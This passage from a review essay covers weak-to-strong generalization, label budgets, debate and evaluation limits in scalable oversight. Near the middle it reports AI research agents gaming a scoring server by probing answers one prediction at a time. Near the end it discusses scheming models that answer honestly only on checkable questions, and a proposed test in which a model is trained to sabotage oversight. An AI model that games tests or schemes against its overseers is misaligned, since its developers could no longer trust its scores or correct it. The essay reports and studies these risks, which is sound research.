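The count is more encouraging than those tests. If the loss were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, it would help on 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Because the tests that account for the size of each change are less favourable, the loss seems to have helped often but by small amounts, and to have done more damage on the few datasets where it hurt. A developer with one task and no correct answers could not tell in advance whether the loss would help or hurt.

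EleutherAI also tried relabelling the training data with the student's own predictions, training only on examples where the student was unsure, and dropping the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier. None of these methods consistently helped. The classifiers were trained on the weak labels, so they had no independent information about which ones were wrong.

### Using correct answers to sort weak labels

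Correct answers can supply that information. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of its answer to predict whether the weak label is right. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the weak labels on a new dataset. The strong model trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

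On five multiple-choice benchmarks, the weak teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6% accuracy. The strong model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.3% without finetuning. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised its accuracy to 83.8%, compared with 84.9% for trusted weak labels and 85.2% for the same number of correct labels. Across eight students from two model families, results with trusted weak labels were statistically indistinguishable from results with correct labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

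These results don't show that the method saves on labelling. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on about 100,000 correctly labelled examples from MMLU. The comparison student used at most 2,000 correct labels per benchmark, or 10,000 across all five. At $1 per label, the network's labels would cost about $100,000 and the comparison student's at most $10,000. The approach makes financial sense if someone has already labelled a similar dataset. A network trained on chess puzzles was of little use for multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.556, so a developer can't rely on labels from a very different task.

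Smaller labelled sets may be enough. On chess, a network trained on 1,000 labelled puzzles distinguished right from wrong weak labels with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.96 for one trained on 50,000. A method that used only five worked examples also came close on the benchmarks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave the examples to the teacher and kept the weak labels in which it was most confident. Qwen3-8B then reached 84.8%, 0.1 points below its score with the trust network. With OLMo2-13B as the student, the trust network's advantage was larger, at 80.9% compared with 77.9%.

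On chess, trusted weak labels sometimes worked better than correct ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on 50,000 trusted labels, and 39.9% after training on 50,000 correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the few wrong moves in the trusted set with the official answers, the score was still 43.6%, so most of the gain came from which puzzles the network selected, and it favoured easier ones. OLMo2-7B, however, did much better with correct labels, solving 52.9% of puzzles compared with 41.2% with trusted labels.

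Preferring easy puzzles is compatible with uncertainty sampling because the first method selects weak labels, which are more likely to be right on easy questions, and the second selects expert labels, which add most where the model is unsure. A developer could use trusted weak labels for the first round of finetuning and buy expert labels for the hardest questions in the second.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. This training uses correct answers to science questions from a dataset called ARC. When the estimate is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

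With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, plain weak-to-strong training reached 88.1% accuracy on SciQ, 80.9% on BoolQ and 81.4% on CosmosQA. The selective method raised each by 2.5 points, to 90.6%, 83.4% and 83.9%. The confidence loss scored lower than the selective method on all three, at 89.5%, 82.5% and 81.3%, though another modified loss came within 0.1 points of the selective method on BoolQ. Training on correct labels gave between 89.7% and 93.4%.

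Part of the gain needed no correct labels. When Lang and colleagues removed the estimate of what the model knows and kept only the adjustment towards similar questions, accuracy was 89.9% on SciQ, 82.3% on BoolQ and 81.4% on CosmosQA. The ARC labels therefore added about 0.7, 1.1 and 2.5 points respectively. Lang and colleagues don't report how many ARC labels they used. The methods they compared against trained on weak labels alone, so labelling costs weren't equal in this comparison either, and the same ARC labels might have helped as much in an ordinary second round of finetuning.

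### Searching for methods automatically

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. Two researchers had tuned four existing methods for seven days and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

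Many of the agents' methods also sort or correct weak labels. One, which recovered 75% of the gap, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best match patterns in the strong model's activations. Another, which recovered 78%, estimates how often the weak labeller errs on different kinds of example, uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's own judgement, and retrains the student on the result.

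The students trained without correct labels, but the agents' search depended on them. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, which turned the test set into a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but agents that didn't cheat could still use the scores to choose among many variants. A developer would have to pay for those correct answers. Wen and colleagues did not count that cost or test how well students would have done if trained on the same answers.

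Results on other tasks are better evidence that the methods are useful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, after some retuning but no change to the method itself. The second method tested recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not elicited the model's own judgements well enough, because they asked it to choose between two replies without reasoning first.

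## What do the results mean for scalable oversight?

Mallen and Belrose's results apply most directly when people could judge an AI's work correctly but can't afford to do it often. If nobody could judge the work correctly, developers can't buy high-quality labels and have only weak ones. Researchers disagree about which situation deserves more attention.

### Work that people can't judge, and work they can't afford to

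In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris argues that a central problem in scalable oversight is that an AI takes too many actions for people to examine each one thoroughly. People could eventually understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but they have to limit the time they spend on each, which limits how subtle a flaw they can catch. Discussions of scalable oversight usually start from a very powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for people to understand. Shlegeris accepts that this is part of the problem but considers it less central.

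Suppose an AI submits 10,000 code changes a week to a company with 500 hours of expert time to check them. That allows three minutes per change, too little to find a well-hidden security flaw. The company could instead spend two hours on each of 250 changes, train a model on those verdicts and have it judge the rest. Mallen and Belrose's experiments offer evidence about how good such a model might be, and about whether the company should replace some of the two-hour verdicts with a larger number of hasty ones.

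Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for subtle enough actions, because checking a single one would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that its developers would miss even if they spent the project's entire budget checking it, though they could easily miss it with a realistic budget per action. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable relative to their overseers.

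Shlegeris also asked for careful research on the tradeoff between label quality and quantity, and on how it changes with model size. He guessed that if larger models learn more from each label, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Mallen and Belrose took up the question three months later, and their scaling test gives his guess some support, since the larger Llama needed fewer correct answers. But they tested only classification, while Shlegeris was thinking of reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and learns from rewards. Their label prices also leave out delay, which Shlegeris treats as a separate problem because AI agents may have to wait for a review before they can act.

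### Does weak-to-strong generalization count as scalable oversight?

Some researchers, including Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use "scalable oversight" only for methods that make the supervisor stronger. In their account, scalable oversight improves the labels until the supervisor is again more capable than the model, while weak-to-strong generalization aims to make the model learn the right thing from imperfect labels. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* also treats the two as complementary, and adds that either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly.

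Mallen and Belrose prefer Amodei and colleagues' older, broader definition of scalable oversight, which includes weak-to-strong generalization and their own methods. In January 2025, a contributor to an AI safety forum compared several published definitions and found the same split: weak-to-strong methods are a kind of scalable oversight under the broad definitions, but seem to be an alternative to it under the narrow one. One commenter replied that weak-to-strong generalization is a phenomenon that oversight methods can exploit, and that people should still ultimately be the weak teachers.

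The experiments don't depend on the choice of definition, but that choice can affect what researchers compare. Radhakrishnan and colleagues want researchers to treat the two approaches as one research direction and test them against each other. By that standard, Mallen and Belrose's comparison is incomplete, because none of the options they consider involves spending money on helping the labeller.

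### Better labels and better use of labels

Developers can help labellers produce more accurate labels through methods such as debate and assisted review. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In assisted review, an AI points out possible flaws and a person checks whether they are real. Mallen and Belrose instead take the accuracy of the labels as given and try to make the best use of them.

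The two approaches complement each other because assistance changes the price and accuracy of labels, which determine the best split between cheap and expert labels. Suppose an AI assistant cuts the cost of an expert label from $1 to 60 cents with no loss of accuracy. The 1,024 correct answers that brought Llama near convergence would then cost about $614, so the quality-dominant regime would begin at a lower budget. If the assistant instead made cheap labels more accurate at the same price, developers would need fewer expert labels, as happened when Mallen and Belrose switched to a larger weak labeller.

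Some savings on expert labels look realistic. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* reports an experiment in which models labelled articles for media bias and experts labelled the uncertain cases. Using GPT alone saved about 14% of the expert labels, and using Claude alone saved about 8%. A system that chose the better model for each article saved about 42%, but its error was 4.6%, compared with about 4% for either model alone.

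The evidence on assisted judges is more mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to programming and logic problems, and a weaker model judge whether they were correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the proposer argue unopposed. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could use a single critique and skip the rest of the debate.

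On the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and having the critic made no difference to the score. The judges in those pairs also checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic. This should worry a developer who plans to train on the labels, because if judges repeat what a critic tells them, the labels will contain the critic's systematic mistakes, which a student picks up easily.

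*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and the researchers had arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the answers, did not help. The gain from debate is substantial, but a label that is right 57.6% of the time is still very weak, and reading a debate takes longer than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%, but all of them have to be paid.

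An earlier test of assisted review at OpenAI was inconclusive. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes training a model to point out bugs in code. People who saw its criticisms were better on average at spotting faulty solutions, but the difference could have been noise. Leike expected a stronger critic to have a clearer effect.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest a way to combine assistance with weak-to-strong training. A person asks the model to criticise two AI replies, then chooses between them and records how confident they are in the choice. The developer trains a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all the choices with a confidence loss. A natural addition would be expert labels for some of the uncertain cases, which would make the scheme a version of Mallen and Belrose's budget problem.

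### How far do the findings carry?

Mallen and Belrose tested only yes-or-no judgements, which is a fairly mild limit for an overseer who only wants a verdict. They argue that such judgements cover many practical cases, including whether a complex AI action is acceptable. Leike also frames the whole oversight problem as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or whether anybody came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Training a model to write a program is harder than training it to judge one, because the model first has to produce something worth rewarding. Mallen and Belrose concede that tasks like writing programs may bring further difficulties.

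Using a small language model in place of a cheap human labeller is a more serious problem. Leike, a co-author of the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, pointed out that people differ from small models and called the comparison reasoning by analogy. Carro and colleagues found such a difference when they tested debate. It helped people, but accuracy rose only from 84.9% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance. Those two judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain. In other tests the AI judges started from simulated mistaken beliefs, but in most settings debate still brought no improvement comparable to that seen in people.

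People can also be weak labellers in ways that are hard to notice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes five annotators working on a task that pretrained models do far better than people. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions, so a developer who checked only for contradictions would have missed the errors. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiments resemble tasks that challenge human experts.

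They did not test very high accuracy either, though oversight may well need it, because their benchmarks aren't reliable enough to measure anything above 99%. Suppose one code change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on both flawed and sound code. Out of 10,000 changes, it would catch about 10 flaws and raise about 100 false alarms. At 87% accuracy, close to the best that Llama reached, it would catch about nine flaws and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Mallen and Belrose think the best split between label quantity and quality could shift in either direction at very high accuracy. Correct answers might matter more because they settle borderline cases, or less because a model that reliable may already represent the task so clearly that a few labels are enough to elicit its knowledge.

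Another limit is that the benchmarks cover familiar subjects. A commenter on Mallen's announcement called the paper a great first stab but asked for data closer to the real problem, especially people's preferences between AI agents' attempts at difficult tasks. The commenter also wanted human labellers and a cleaner scaling test on a family of models trained in the same way. The Llama 3 family had only about three such models at the time.

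For unfamiliar subjects, Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest training the model in another difficult field where people can judge the results better. Their example is designing secure cryptographic protocols, which they suggest could be as hard as AI safety research, though people have made more progress on it. A developer could buy good labels in that field and hope that what the model learns carries over. Mallen and Belrose mention this kind of transfer as a direction for later work, and it would give a developer a third way to spend the budget.

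All of this assumes that the model isn't working against its developers. A scheming model, which pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own, might answer honestly on the kinds of questions people can check and dishonestly elsewhere. In announcing the paper, Mallen warned that for some inputs a policy of deliberately generalizing wrongly might be more salient than the one the developers want. The labels would then elicit the wrong behaviour, and developers could not detect it using correct labels on checkable questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a severe test, in which one team trains a model to sabotage an oversight method and another team has to make the method work anyway. They were unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would pass.

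Leike is more hopeful. He argues that if developers could fully elicit what a model knows, they could use that model to monitor others, and an AI of similar ability would struggle to misbehave undetected, provided that bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce. This is a good reason to work on elicitation, but it doesn't remove Mallen's worry, since the monitor could be scheming too.

### Can developers do without labels?

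The forum contributor who compared the definitions also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model is honest and knows more. The strong model could label the data itself, almost for free. Several groups have tried this, and it works surprisingly well on standard benchmarks.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had a pretrained model label a few questions, then put those answers into its prompt as examples and had it label more. They also made its labels logically consistent, so that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem could not both be labeled correct. Finetuning on these labels recovered 91% to 99% of the performance gap between the model before finetuning and one finetuned on correct labels. Even prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the corresponding gap for prompting,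 which fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that the quality of prompt examples hardly matters.

Those results come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels gained roughly another ten points, while the label-free methods gained less and in most cases stayed level or got worse. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger runs teach the model something new, as Llama's largest runs may have done.

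A model without labels may also answer the wrong question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a test in which the "better" of two poems is whichever mentions the sun. The model had no way to infer this rule, and the label-free method did no better than guessing. A few correct labels might well have been enough to reveal the rule.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues looked for failures of this kind under more realistic conditions. They gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether politicians' and other public statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning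 instead.

They also tried unbalanced data, which is what an overseer looking for rare flaws would have. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. The only method to exceed that was a probe trained instead on correct labels for an unrelated and very easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. On maths problems, though, two of the label-free probes did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution in the training set was wrong, and clearly worse when every solution was right.

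Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of maths solutions and political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Every method without correct labels for the task gave the opinions scores about as confident as those it gave the maths, even where its maths scores were accurate.

Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but not finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show that Mallen and Belrose's students would fail in the same way. But the results do give reason to doubt that the quantity-dominant regime would look as good on real data. Mallen and Belrose drew their training examples from a balanced pool of questions that all had answers. If a weak labeller sorted statements by politics, its student could learn to do the same. Without correct labels to test against,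 a developer might not discover this until the model failed in use.

### Why checking needs its own labels

A developer with $64 gets the best student by spending all of it on weak labels, but then cannot tell how good that student is. Weak labels can even make the worse of two students look better. Suppose the weak labeller is right on 70 of 100 questions. Student A gets those 70 right and five more, and student B gets the same 70 right and 15 more. The students disagree with the weak labels only where they correct a mistake, so A agrees with 95 of the labels and B with only 85, even though B is the better student. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a weak judge always reverses the ranking when the models are right wherever the judge is right.

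A small set of correct labels can fix the bias. The developer scores the student against weak labels on many questions, then uses the questions with correct answers to estimate how far off those scores are:

estimated accuracy = average weak score + average (true score − weak score)

The first average comes from the large set and the second from the small one. A weighted version of this estimate can make the correct labels go further, as if there were more of them, but even with unlimited weak labels it multiplies their number by at most

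1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the weak scores. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better using the scores alone. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case weak labels can at best do the work of doubling the correct ones.

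That condition holds whenever weak-to-strong training succeeds, but the actual saving is often much smaller than the limit. If a student is 80% accurate, its supervisor is 70% accurate and their mistakes are independent, ρ² is about 0.11, so adding unlimited weak labels helps only as much as having 12% more correct labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

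The proof assumes that the developer picks test questions uniformly at random and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, the developer could need as few as a quarter as many correct labels, so a good critic could help with testing as well as training. More careful sampling can also help a little. But the limit applies to human crowdworkers as well as AI judges if they are less accurate than the model.

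A strong student can make up for some of the mistakes in its training labels, but nothing similar corrects mistakes in test labels. To measure an accuracy of about 80% with a standard error of two points, a developer needs 400 correct labels, or at least 200 even if weak labels help as much as possible. Those 200 would cost $200, three times the training budget at the top of the quantity-dominant regime. A test with 64 correct labels has a standard error of five points, so it can detect a student that has learned nothing, but it isn't precise enough to choose between similar training methods.

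Rare flaws make testing even harder. If one code change in 1,000 is flawed, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing no flaws, and a sample without flaws can't show whether the student would catch one. Leike suggests making test cases by deliberately inserting flaws into existing work, which gives a developer pairs of versions, one almost certainly worse than the other. He warns that it is difficult to make the inserted flaws look natural, and a student could do well on them while missing the kind that an AI would write.
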